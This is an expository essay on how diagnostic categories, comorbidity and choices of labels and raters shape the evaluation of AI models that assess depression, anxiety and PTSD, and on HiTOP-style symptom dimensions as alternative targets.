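The manuals may also split one illness into several. *A Network View on Psychiatric Disorders* compares the DSM to a list of every colour the eye can distinguish, when a list of primary colours and their common mixtures would do. *Psychiatric comorbidity* (Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a 28-year-old man with hallucinations and delusions of persecution who also spends hours a day on obsessions and compulsions, especially washing. ICD-10 would put all his symptoms under schizophrenia. DSM-5 leaves the clinician to decide whether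 schizophrenia better explains the washing, and if it doesn't, the man also has obsessive–compulsive disorder. A model that correctly detected his obsessions and added that second diagnosis could be right by DSM-5 and wrong by ICD-10. Boberg's doctors had similar trouble with one of their schizophrenia cases.

Nordgaard and colleagues suspect that much reported comorbidity is an artefact of ignoring such rules of precedence, citing the Danish and Dunedin studies as examples. The criticism has some merit for the Danish records, where a revised diagnosis can look like a second illness. About one in ten people with a new mood disorder received a neurotic diagnosis within a month, which is more likely to reflect a doctor's uncertainty than a new disorder. The criticism also applies to the 76% figure from the American survey, which deliberately left the rules out. It is less convincing for the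 Dunedin study, because Caspi and colleagues state that their diagnoses followed the DSM's exclusion criteria.

### "Pure" patients and healthy controls

Researchers often avoid comorbidity when they build a diagnostic model. They recruit people with depression and no other disorder, along with healthy people of similar age and sex, and train a program to tell the two groups apart. This is sound reasoning for a laboratory question, because if the patients have only depression, a difference between the groups is more likely to come from depression.

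But such patients are unusual. A study that excluded anyone who had ever had another disorder would have excluded 86% of the Dunedin participants with depression, anxiety or a related condition. Even if it counted only other disorders from the past year, it would have excluded three-quarters of the younger adults with depression in the American survey. The remaining participants would also tend to have milder cases.

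The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. As an invented example, suppose a model flags 80% of depressed people, 10% of healthy people and 50% of people who are anxious but not depressed. In a study of 50 depressed and 50 healthy people, it flags 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, so 89% of its flags are right. A clinic then uses it on 100 patients, of whom 30 are depressed, 50 are anxious but not depressed, and 20 have neither problem. It flags 24, 25 and 2 of them respectively, so only 24 of its 51 flags, or 47%, are right.

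Part of that fall comes from the smaller share of depressed people in the clinic. If the other 70 patients had all been healthy, 77% of the flags would have been right. The anxious patients account for the remaining 30 points. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 67%, below the 70% that calling nobody depressed would achieve. The developers would have had no warning, because a study without anxious patients could not have measured how many of them the model flags.

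The same design also affects which model the developers choose. Compare one that responds to general distress with one that responds to loss of pleasure, again with invented figures:

| | Distress model | Loss-of-pleasure model |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Anxious, non-depressed people flagged | 80% | 20% |
| Healthy people flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy with 50 depressed and 50 healthy people | 90% | 80% |
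| Accuracy in the clinic | 55% | 79% |
| Share of clinic flags that are right | 39% | 64% |

Anyone comparing the two models on depressed and healthy people would choose the distress model, but it would do far worse in the clinic. Training also favours detecting distress. A model trained to separate depressed people from healthy ones gives most weight to whatever differs most between them, and training doesn't penalise it if anxious people differ from healthy ones in the same way.

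There is some evidence that distress is the easiest pattern to find. In *Uncovering psychiatric phenotypes using unsupervised machine learning*, Hofman, Lier and colleagues (2023) gave an algorithm the answers of 6,602 middle-aged and older people in Rotterdam to questionnaires on depression, anxiety and sleep, without any diagnoses. The algorithm's four groups ran roughly from people with few complaints of any kind to people with the most complaints across all three areas, rather than separating depression, anxiety and poor sleep. The largest cluster of questions also drew on all three questionnaires. However, most participants were well, and the researchers reduced each answer to "symptom" or "no symptom", which may have hidden finer differences between disorders.

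### How well could an anxiety detector find depression?

Survey data can replace some of the invented figures. In *Mental health multimorbidity and physical conditions in children aged 6–17 years*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 survey in which the parents of 30,556 American children reported what healthcare providers had diagnosed. By these reports, 6.7% of the children had been diagnosed with depression, 14.7% with anxiety, and 5.2% with both. Only 0.8% had depression and none of the eight other conditions on the list, which included learning and speech disorders.

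Imagine a model that identifies every child with an anxiety diagnosis, makes no mistakes, and has no information about depression at all. If its developers presented it as a depression detector, it would find 78% of the depressed children (5.2 out of 6.7) and correctly clear 90% of the others. That is close to the 80% and 90% of the model in the first example. Its AUC depends almost entirely on the comparison group:

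| Depressed children compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with none of the nine conditions | 78% | 100% | 0.89 |
| All children without depression | 78% | 90% | 0.84 |
| Children with anxiety but not depression | 78% | 0% | 0.39 |

In the last row the model does worse than guessing, because it flags every anxious child but misses the depressed children who have no anxiety. Even in the general population, only 35% of the children it flagged would have depression. Parents' reports are imperfect, and some children may have received both diagnoses for the same symptoms, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between the rows. A model can reach an AUC of 0.89 against healthy controls without learning anything specific to depression. In practice, language models have failed to distinguish depression from PTSD, and one benchmark for such models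 leaves out records with more than one diagnosis.

Adding anxious patients to the comparison group would show whether a model is detecting anxiety rather than depression. But if researchers add people who have only anxiety and still exclude depressed patients who also have it, the model will learn to treat signs of anxiety as evidence against depression. It will then tend to miss depression in people who have both. More than three in four of the depressed children in the survey also had anxiety.

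### Models with several labels

A model that has to pick one diagnosis from a list assigns probabilities that must add up to 100%, so a higher figure for anxiety leaves less for depression. A patient who plainly has both might get 50% for each, but so might a patient who has only one, if the model can't distinguish the two disorders.

A multi-label model gives a separate answer for each disorder, so it can put the same patient at 90% for depression and 85% for anxiety. Developers train it on patients labelled with all their recorded diagnoses, so anxious people without depression count as negative examples of depression, and people with both count as positive ones. This addresses the worst fault of comparing patients only with healthy people, because training would penalize a model that wrongly flagged half the anxious patients as depressed.

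It also needs a full set of labels for every patient. A doctor who has recorded depression may see no reason to add anxiety, especially if the treatment would be the same. The model will then treat the patient as not having anxiety.

A model that only detects distress can still have a high average score. For example, a group of 100 patients might include 40 with both depression and anxiety, 30 with only anxiety, 10 with only depression and 20 with neither. A model that says "both" for anyone with either disorder and "neither" for the rest will be right about depression in 70 patients and about anxiety in 90. Its average accuracy is 80%, although it cannot tell the two disorders apart. Scoring the 40 patients with a single disorder separately would reveal the problem, because the model gets one of the two answers wrong for each of them.

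Examples of each combination become scarcer as the number of disorders grows. The 19 disorders in the American survey allow 524,288 combinations, of which 433 occurred. Nearly 80% of these involved three or more disorders, but only 27% of the people with any disorder had one of these larger combinations, so most of the larger combinations must have been rare. The links between pairs of disorders did not fully account for how often the larger combinations occurred, so common pairs alone may not be enough for a developer to work out the rare combinations.

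Extra labels also cannot settle where one disorder ends and another begins. A multi-label model trained on ICD-10 diagnoses would tend to leave out obsessive–compulsive disorder for the man with the washing compulsions, while one trained on DSM-5 diagnoses might include it. The choice can affect treatment. Nordgaard and colleagues also describe a man with schizophrenia who was diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder at 28 because he was restless and could not concentrate, though both problems are also common in schizophrenia. A model that reproduced this second label would be marked correct, and the label could lead a doctor to prescribe a stimulant, which some studies have linked to worsening psychosis in people with schizophrenia.

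## What do language models follow when they assess a patient?

A supervised model learns what counts as depression from one set of labels, while a large language model has several sources. Its developers first train it to predict text, which includes diagnostic criteria, textbooks, case reports, and forum posts in which people call themselves depressed after a bad week. They then tune it on human ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method: people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model to produce replies that the second one scores highly. Finally, the user writes a prompt, which may ask for a DSM diagnosis, a questionnaire score or advice.

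These influences could lead a model to different answers about Nadia. A model following the DSM criteria would tend to count her symptoms. People usually associate depression with sadness, which she denies. She would score lower under a prompt limited to symptoms she has explicitly reported than under one for a psychiatrist's overall impression. Nobody can tell from the training data alone which influence will prevail, so researchers give models cases and compare their answers with some standard, and the meaning of a model's good score depends on that standard.

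### Cases written from the manual

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply the DSM-5. Its developers worked with two experts to turn the criteria for 23 disorders into a network of rules about symptoms, durations and exclusions. Three language models then wrote 24,750 cases from those rules, each with four diagnoses to choose from. The cases are of four kinds:

- a complete summary, like a medical chart, of a patient with one disorder
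- a patient's own account, with some of the evidence missing
- an account that fits two disorders, because it omits the detail that would separate them
- an account that includes this detail, so that only one disorder fits

For the last two kinds, a model may choose one or more diagnoses and gets credit only for exactly the right set. These are the results for five of the 22 models:

| Model | Complete summary | Patient's account | Two disorders fit | Only one fits |
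|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90% | 78% | 55% | 3% |

All five models did well on the complete summaries. When disorders overlapped, the commercial models tended to give only one diagnosis even when two fitted, while the open models tended to list several even when the account ruled out all but one. When only one diagnosis fitted, all the models did well once the prompt told them to choose a single answer. They evidently encoded much of the necessary knowledge but were poor at determining how many diagnoses the evidence supported.

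The overall score partly hides this weakness, because the test has twice as many cases of the last kind as of the ambiguous kind. A model that always gave one diagnosis, and was right whenever only one was correct, would score 74% without identifying any ambiguous cases. The best actual score was 63%. The models tested were leading ones in late 2025, and later models may do better.

A model succeeds on this test by following the DSM. The labels are correct by construction, so a model could score perfectly even if every criticism of the DSM's categories were true. The patients' accounts are a partial exception, because the developers deliberately left them short of the DSM's thresholds while keeping enough evidence for their experts to settle on one disorder. A model that applied the thresholds strictly would diagnose none of these patients. To score well here, it has to pick the most likely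 disorder from incomplete information, as a clinician might at a first appointment.

### Records from real hospitals

In *MentalSeek-Dx*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called MentalDx Bench from 712 real psychiatric records. Each record includes the patient's main complaint, history, examination and test results. Two senior psychiatrists independently diagnosed each patient with one of 76 ICD-11 disorders, then met to settle their disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) before meeting was above 0.8.

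Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both chose the right broad category, such as mood disorders, for 81% of patients, but the right disorder for only 60% and 54%. Claude's 60% was the best result among 18 models. Scores for eating disorders reached 94%, but no model got above 46% for mood disorders or for schizophrenia and related conditions. These results are much lower than those on MentalBench's complete summaries, partly because the models had to choose from 76 disorders instead of four. Random labelling errors probably don't explain the low scores, since labels with a kappa above 0.8 would allow much higher ones.

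Psychiatrists reviewed 360 of the wrong answers. The most common faults were making a wrong inference (25%), failing to identify the condition (22%) and omitting symptoms (21%). Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to link symptom keywords directly to disease names, whereas a psychiatrist forms several hypotheses and rules them out. The review is consistent with that explanation, but it covered only errors, so it can't establish how the models reached their correct answers.

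The psychiatrists agreed closely partly because Sun and colleagues left out records with an incomplete assessment, an ambiguous conclusion or more than one disorder. They would have excluded a record that left open whether Nadia's exhaustion came from depression or diabetes. Both psychiatrists also read the same notes, whose author had already chosen which facts to record. A model that scores well on this test therefore agrees with psychiatrists about clear cases that another doctor has written up. Its score would be little evidence of how it would assess the typical patient in a clinic where most depressed patients have a second disorder.

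### When a patient seems to be coping

A model's task is harder when nobody has selected the relevant facts for it. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences, their emotions and the support they had received. The interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. The labels came from a separate SCID interview.

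GPT-4.1 Mini was the most accurate of the five models tested on each of the three specific disorders, at 86% for depression, 81% for PTSD and 72% for anxiety. But each disorder was absent in most participants, so answering "no" for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time for depression, 77% for PTSD and 73% for anxiety. GPT-4.1 Mini barely improved on that for depression and did slightly worse for anxiety.

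Zhu and colleagues then tried to find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed some cases. The model wrote a short rationale before each answer, and they counted the words in it about symptoms, impaired functioning and "protective" circumstances such as coping well, still managing at work or having supportive friends. For both anxiety and PTSD, the rationales for missed cases contained more words about symptoms than the rationales for detected cases. The rationales for missed anxiety cases also contained more protective language. For depression, the rationales for missed cases contained less about impairment.

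Across anxiety, depression and PTSD, words about impairment made GPT-4.1 Mini more likely to answer "yes", and protective words made it more likely to answer "no". The same words were only weakly related to the SCID diagnoses, so the model's answers seem to depend more on whether a person is coping than the diagnoses do. Yet someone who is very distressed but still functioning can meet the DSM criteria for major depression. A model with this tendency might answer "no" for Nadia because she still goes to work.

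Some of these results may simply reflect how symptom words were counted. A rationale that rules out flashbacks has to mention flashbacks, so a keyword count that ignored negation would find many symptom words in the rationales for "no" answers. The model produces each rationale alongside its answer, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect the computation behind the decision. The analysis also covers only one fairly small model, which read each interview once and could not ask follow-up questions.

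### One interview, 880 raters

A model's assessment also depends on choices unrelated to the patient. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, published in October 2026, Baihan Lin measured how much those choices matter. Lin gave 11 open models five different instructions: complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist, answer as the participant would, use every cue including tone, or count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported. The models read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation, and answered in digits or letters. Combining these options with several ways of turning the answers into a score produced 880 "raters".

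Lin applied all of them to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and compared the results with the participants' own PHQ-8 scores, counting 10 or more as depressed. Stable differences between participants explained only 10.5% of the variance in the models' scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%, so the scores did not mainly reflect the participants. Some of the remaining variance involved both, as when one model rated a particular person unusually high. Even counting all of that toward the participants, their share was only 31%.

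One participant scored 5 on the PHQ-8, well below the threshold, but half of the 880 raters flagged this person as depressed. No participant received the same verdict from every rater.

Poor raters explained only part of the disagreement. Two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants. Because so many combinations might include some that no sensible developer would use, Lin also looked at 44 raters with conventional instructions, digit answers and summed symptom scores. Pairs of these disagreed on 31% of participants. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but a developer can identify those raters only by testing them on labelled patients.

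Raters with similar AUCs can disagree this much because adding five points to everyone's score leaves the AUC unchanged but puts many more people over the threshold. Lin compares typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of whom count as depressed on their own PHQ-8 scores, the first would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80 and miss only one of the 30, but 51 of its flags would be wrong.

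Trivial changes could shift the scores in this way. In one version of the prompt, the letter A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". When Lin reversed the letters, the share of people flagged typically moved by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Running a compressed version of the same model with different software typically changed 21% of decisions. A software update could therefore change the results of a clinic's patients even if the patients had not changed.

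Lin also tested a repair, using 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Among the other participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Before the repair, the average rater was less accurate than calling nobody depressed, which would have been right about 70% of the time. The repair corrects how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them, and the raters ranked people differently. Even when each flagged the same number of people, two raters with adequate AUCs disagreed on 18% of participants.

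It is unclear whether the raters were detecting depression in particular. Only 4% of them tracked PHQ-8 scores significantly better than PTSD scores, but participants' scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so these data could hardly separate the two conditions. More suggestively, among people below the depression threshold, the raters flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted, as one would expect from models that respond to general distress. People in this group who talked more were also flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted.

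The main results held when Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews. Pairs of adequate raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. But both sets of interviews came from one laboratory, and the models were judged against a self-report questionnaire rather than a diagnosis. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed with each other more than the models. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and Lin scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of letting the models reason first. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at flagging the right number of people.

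### Larger and newer models

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate people's scores on a PTSD questionnaire from recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. On a subset of 187 interviews, GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the actual questionnaire scores, compared with 0.44 for two expert human raters.

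GPT-5 was also more specific than Lin's raters. Its PTSD estimates identified people with a recorded PTSD diagnosis with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety, and were almost unrelated to alcohol problems. When Kaliosis and colleagues controlled for the person's current questionnaire score, the estimates still helped predict PTSD symptoms about a year later, though the contribution was small (a partial correlation of 0.13). GPT-5 therefore detected at least something beyond the current questionnaire score.

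GPT-5 predicted the patients' questionnaire answers better than the two experts did, but this makes it a better judge of PTSD only if the questionnaire is a better standard than the experts. The experts agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a reliability of 0.96, yet their ratings matched the questionnaire only moderately. They were consistently judging something that differed from what the patients reported.

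The prompt still affected the scores. When Kaliosis and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 70B, how scores were distributed in the sample, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8, but its correlation with the real scores rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. As with Lin's raters, the change affected the level of the scores much more than their ranking.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Two clinicians who read the same case agreed 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. The chatbots therefore agreed with clinicians nearly as often as clinicians agreed with each other. Because the clinicians disagreed so often, the result can't establish whether the chatbots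 or the clinicians were right when they differed.

In all these studies, the models were given the evidence. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) instead describes a system that conducts the psychiatric interview itself, so it must decide what to ask next. Its developers evaluate the interview separately from the diagnosis. This is useful because a model that never asked Nadia about her choir might reason correctly from the answers it had and still miss her loss of interest.

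### Clinicians who rate the replies

Many people who describe their distress to a chatbot never ask for a diagnosis. In these cases, developers often ask clinicians what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the safety of the model's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

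The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies they found undesirable. If each clinician rejected half of them, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected a fifth, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. In OpenAI's automated tests, the new model complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians had helped review those guidelines, but the score still measures how well the model follows what the company wrote.

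Jafari and colleagues examined why clinicians disagree. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session in which they practised using the scales and discussed them. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

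Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, including nearly all of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews afterwards showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, and a model trained on such averages would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

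Jafari and colleagues think such differences reflect conflicting clinical philosophies, which better instructions could not resolve. Their three psychiatrists did describe different priorities: avoiding harm, keeping the person engaged, and respecting cultural context. But other studies suggest that more specific questions remove much of the disagreement. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for good replies, such as whether a reply names a particular crisis line. Three clinicians who applied the criteria to a sample of replies reached a kappa of 0.64. When the same clinicians rated the overall safety of each turn in those conversations, kappa was about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues discarded the ratings.

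Specific criteria do not settle what a reply should contain, however. The clinicians agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply included a disclaimer, the element that had divided Jafari's psychiatrists, but the decision to require one had been made earlier. A language model drafted the criteria from a fixed menu that included disclaimers, and after clinicians edited the drafts, 669 of the 718 conversations still had such a criterion. Jafari's lenient psychiatrist, using these criteria, would have marked missing disclaimers as failures without thinking that they mattered.

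Several other studies report agreement between these extremes. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers chatbot conversations with adolescents, three clinicians reached an alpha of 0.55, and much of the difficulty was in deciding when a criterion applied. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters had a kappa of only 0.50 on whether replies met the minimum standard for referring someone to care. Their kappa was 0.88 on whether replies kept to limits on medication advice, but few cases tested this. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that evaluators agreed on 92–99% of judgements about whether replies were adequate, but these percentages are not corrected for chance.

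A developer can also avoid disagreement between raters by using only one. *aipsy-judge* (2026), an automated judge of chatbot replies, has a target that its developers corrected towards a single psychologist's ratings. They describe this target as engineered, not as ground truth. Any of the psychologist's habits could pass into the judge, and then into a chatbot tuned with it.

Existing chatbots do not always judge replies by the clinicians' standard. The best of the 25 models in DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71%. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, beside a reply that met it. For most of the missed criteria, a model could pick out the complying reply when given the criterion, but did not choose it when asked only which message was better to send. Some of this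 was due to style, because models chose the complying reply more often when another model had written it (34% of the time, up from 10%). But in 39% of the explanations about missing crisis resources, the models defended leaving them out. The omissions therefore seem to come at least partly from a different standard of what makes a good reply.

Training can help clinicians agree. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. The clinicians agreed on only 36–48% of ratings, depending on the question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) later trained six clinicians and gave them a detailed 30-item form. Agreement across 90 conversations, measured by alpha, was 0.77. All six worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and received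 feedback between batches, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

The form they used also gives the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that diagnoses a user who may be at risk of suicide. Suppose Nadia told a chatbot, along with her other symptoms, that she sometimes wished she would not wake up. A model tuned to satisfy Spring Health's form would ask about her safety and direct her to human help without telling her that she had depression. That response would get no credit on MentalBench because it leaves out the diagnosis.

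## Would symptom dimensions be better targets?

Nadia scored 9 on the PHQ-9, one point below the usual cut-off, so a dataset with yes-or-no labels would list her as not depressed and discard her score. A developer could instead train a model to predict the score, without anyone having to decide in advance who counts as depressed.

Many critics of the DSM want to replace its diagnoses with graded scales, or dimensions. The best-known proposal is HiTOP, which Kotov, Krueger and colleagues set out in *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (2017). HiTOP groups symptoms by how often they occur in the same people.

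### From symptoms to spectra

The lowest level of HiTOP has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025, *New diagnosis in psychiatry*). Everyone, including people who are well, has a score on each. Symptoms that tend to occur together form syndromes, and related syndromes form "subfactors". One subfactor, Distress, covers low mood, loss of pleasure and constant worry. Another, Fear, covers phobias and other fears with a specific trigger.

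Distress and Fear both belong to internalizing, one of six broad spectra. The others are somatoform (bodily complaints), thought disorder (psychosis), detachment (withdrawal from other people), and impulsive and antagonistic forms of externalizing. Some versions combine the spectra into three broader groups, which *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* lists as emotional dysfunction, psychosis and externalizing. A general factor at the top, often called p, represents whatever all mental health problems have in common.

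Researchers derive these levels mainly by factor analysis, a method for finding a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many measured ones. Suppose thousands of people answer six questions, one each about low mood, loss of pleasure, worry, fear of crowds, fear of heights and fear of spiders. Answers to any two of the first three questions correlate at 0.64, as do answers to any two of the three questions about fears. Answers to questions from different groups correlate at only 0.32.

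Two factors reproduce this pattern. Each question correlates at 0.8 with its own factor, so two questions in the same group correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The two factors, Distress and Fear, correlate at 0.5, so questions from different groups correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. A broader factor could explain the 0.5 if Distress and Fear each correlate with it at about 0.71 (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). In HiTOP, that broader factor is the internalizing spectrum. It correlates with the other spectra, and explaining the correlations among spectra in the same way leads to the general factor.

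HiTOP therefore treats comorbidity as expected. It also better describes people whose diagnosis changes. Shani and Stade cite evidence that 20–50% of people diagnosed with anorexia later develop bulimia. A yes-or-no label for anorexia would change from yes to no for these people, while a set of scores could show which eating problems had changed and which had stayed the same.

Here are invented profiles for Nadia and for Daniel, who had the same diagnosis but none of the same symptoms:

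| | Nadia | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 diagnosis | major depressive disorder | major depressive disorder |
| Internalizing | high | high |
| Distress | high | very high |
| Fear | average | average |
| Detachment | average | high |
| Low mood | average | very high |
| Loss of pleasure | very high | average |
| Insomnia | very high | low |
| Suicidal thoughts | low | high |

The broad scores are almost as uninformative as the diagnosis, and most of the differences appear in the narrow scores. These differences might matter for treatment. In *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection*, Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues (2025) suggest that someone whose depression consists mainly of lethargy and irritability may benefit most from behavioural activation, a therapy that gets people doing things again. Someone as detached as Daniel may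 do better with a therapy that focuses on relationships.

The profile leaves out the cause and course of an illness, which a clinician would want to know. Nadia's fatigue score would be high whether the cause was depression or diabetes, and the DSM at least requires the interviewer to consider which it is. McGorry and colleagues add that HiTOP does not yet cover the stage or course of an illness. Nadia has been ill for six weeks, but someone ill for six years could have the same scores.

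### Three meanings of "dimension"

Researchers use the word "dimension" in three senses, which Hopwood, Morey and Markon distinguish in *What is a psychopathology dimension?* (2023). The loosest is a continuous variable, meaning any graded score. Aftab's example in his newsletter, Psychiatry at the Margins, is a PHQ-9 total. The parts of such a total need not measure the same thing, so even shoe size and blood pressure could be added to make one.

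A symptom dimension is *unidimensional* only if a statistical test shows that a single factor accounts for the correlations between its items. To be *distinct*, it must also be distinguishable from related dimensions, as Distress is from Fear.

Most "dimensional" targets in AI research are only continuous variables. Depression and PTSD scores correlated at 0.84 in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, so a model that had learned only to reproduce the PTSD scores exactly would look like an excellent measure of depression. Using the PHQ-8 total instead of a yes-or-no depression label would not reveal the mistake.

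### What a cut-off throws away

Even the loosest kind of dimension has an advantage over a diagnosis, because a cut-off treats scores of 9 and 10 as opposites and scores of 10 and 27 as the same. Suppose two models estimate the PHQ-9 scores of four people:

| | Actual score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Daniel | 22 | 21 | 11 |
| Third person | 10 | 9 | 24 |
| Fourth person | 3 | 4 | 9 |

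Model A is never wrong by more than one point, while Model B is wrong by almost ten points on average. But with a cut-off of 10, Model A misclassifies Nadia and the third person, so its accuracy is 50%, and Model B classifies everyone correctly. A developer who kept only the labels would choose Model B.

Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022), in *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, report a similar loss in real data. The parents of 288 children rated nine depressive symptoms from 0 to 3 twice, one to two weeks apart. The two sets of totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.83. (This measures agreement for graded scores, and 1 is again perfect.) When the researchers reduced each rating to "symptom" or "no symptom", the figure fell to 0.74. When they applied the DSM-IV rule for major depression, kappa was 0.44, and only 35% of the children who met the criteria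 the first time met them the second time. Kappa and the intraclass correlation are not strictly comparable, but all these figures come from the same parent ratings, scored in different ways.

Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011) pooled 58 studies with 59,575 participants in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*. On average, graded scores were 15% more reliable and 37% more valid than categories. Higher validity would let researchers use much smaller samples. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. If a graded measure raised that correlation by 37%, to 0.27, about 102 would be enough.

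Using a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label could by itself produce a gain of this size. If a symptom score has a bell-shaped distribution and a straight-line relation to some outcome, labelling the top quarter of people "ill" and the rest "well" lowers the correlation with that outcome by about 27%, so the original score's correlation is 36% higher than the label's. This is a good reason to keep the scores, but any reasonable graded score, including a PHQ-9 total, would bring the same benefit, so the result is not evidence for HiTOP's particular dimensions.

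The calculation would not hold if impairment jumped at some number of symptoms, because a cut-off at the jump would then lose much less. Lahey helped to choose the DSM-IV thresholds for disruptive behaviour in children, and in the plots his group used, impairment almost always rose in a straight line with the number of symptoms. For oppositional defiant disorder, the group used an arbitrary level of impairment to help set the required number of symptoms. Lahey says the experience was decisive in turning him against diagnostic categories. He and his colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 183 articles that used statistical methods designed to detect true categories. The results consistently favoured dimensions, although Hengartner and Lehmann (2017), in *Why Psychiatric Research Must Abandon Traditional Diagnostic Classification*, mention inconclusive support for a few real categories.

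### Graded scores in the clinic

The DSM-5 field trials also tested graded scores on the same patients whose diagnoses had proved unreliable. Before each interview, adults answered 23 questions about 13 areas, including anger, sleep, anxiety and psychosis. The questions were called "cross-cutting" because every patient answered them, whatever the diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* reports intraclass correlations of at least 0.64 for 21 of the 23 questions. The other two, both on mania, had correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. For depression, a score that included follow-up questions reached 0.80.

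If the errors on the two occasions were independent, a perfect measure of depression would correlate with that score at about 0.89, the square root of 0.80. The equivalent figure for one clinician's diagnosis was 0.53. A model could therefore reach a much higher correlation with the patients' scores than with one clinician's diagnosis.

However, the raters had changed as well as the scale. Two different clinicians diagnosed each patient, but the same patient answered the questions both times, and someone who plays down her symptoms once will probably do so again. When clinicians used graded scales in the same trials, they were less consistent than the patients. Their intraclass correlations were 0.65 for psychosis and 0.48 for concern about suicide in adults, and 0.39 and 0.19 in children. The trials did not test whether any of these scores were valid.

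There is better evidence that graded scores capture need. Lahey and colleagues cite long-term studies in which people just below a diagnostic threshold were often already impaired and were more likely than others to develop the full disorder later. A model trained on the diagnosis learns to group them with healthy people. McGorry and colleagues report that HiTOP has shown better predictive power than traditional diagnoses, though two of those colleagues, Kotov and Krueger, helped found HiTOP.

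Evidence on treatment is weaker. Argyriou and colleagues reviewed studies of cognitive behavioural therapies for internalizing disorders, looking for HiTOP-like dimensions that predicted who would benefit from which therapy. They found the results promising but preliminary. Trials had measured the same dimension very differently, and many had excluded the more complicated patients, whose results would have shown whether a detailed profile helps. *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* likewise finds no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves patients' outcomes.

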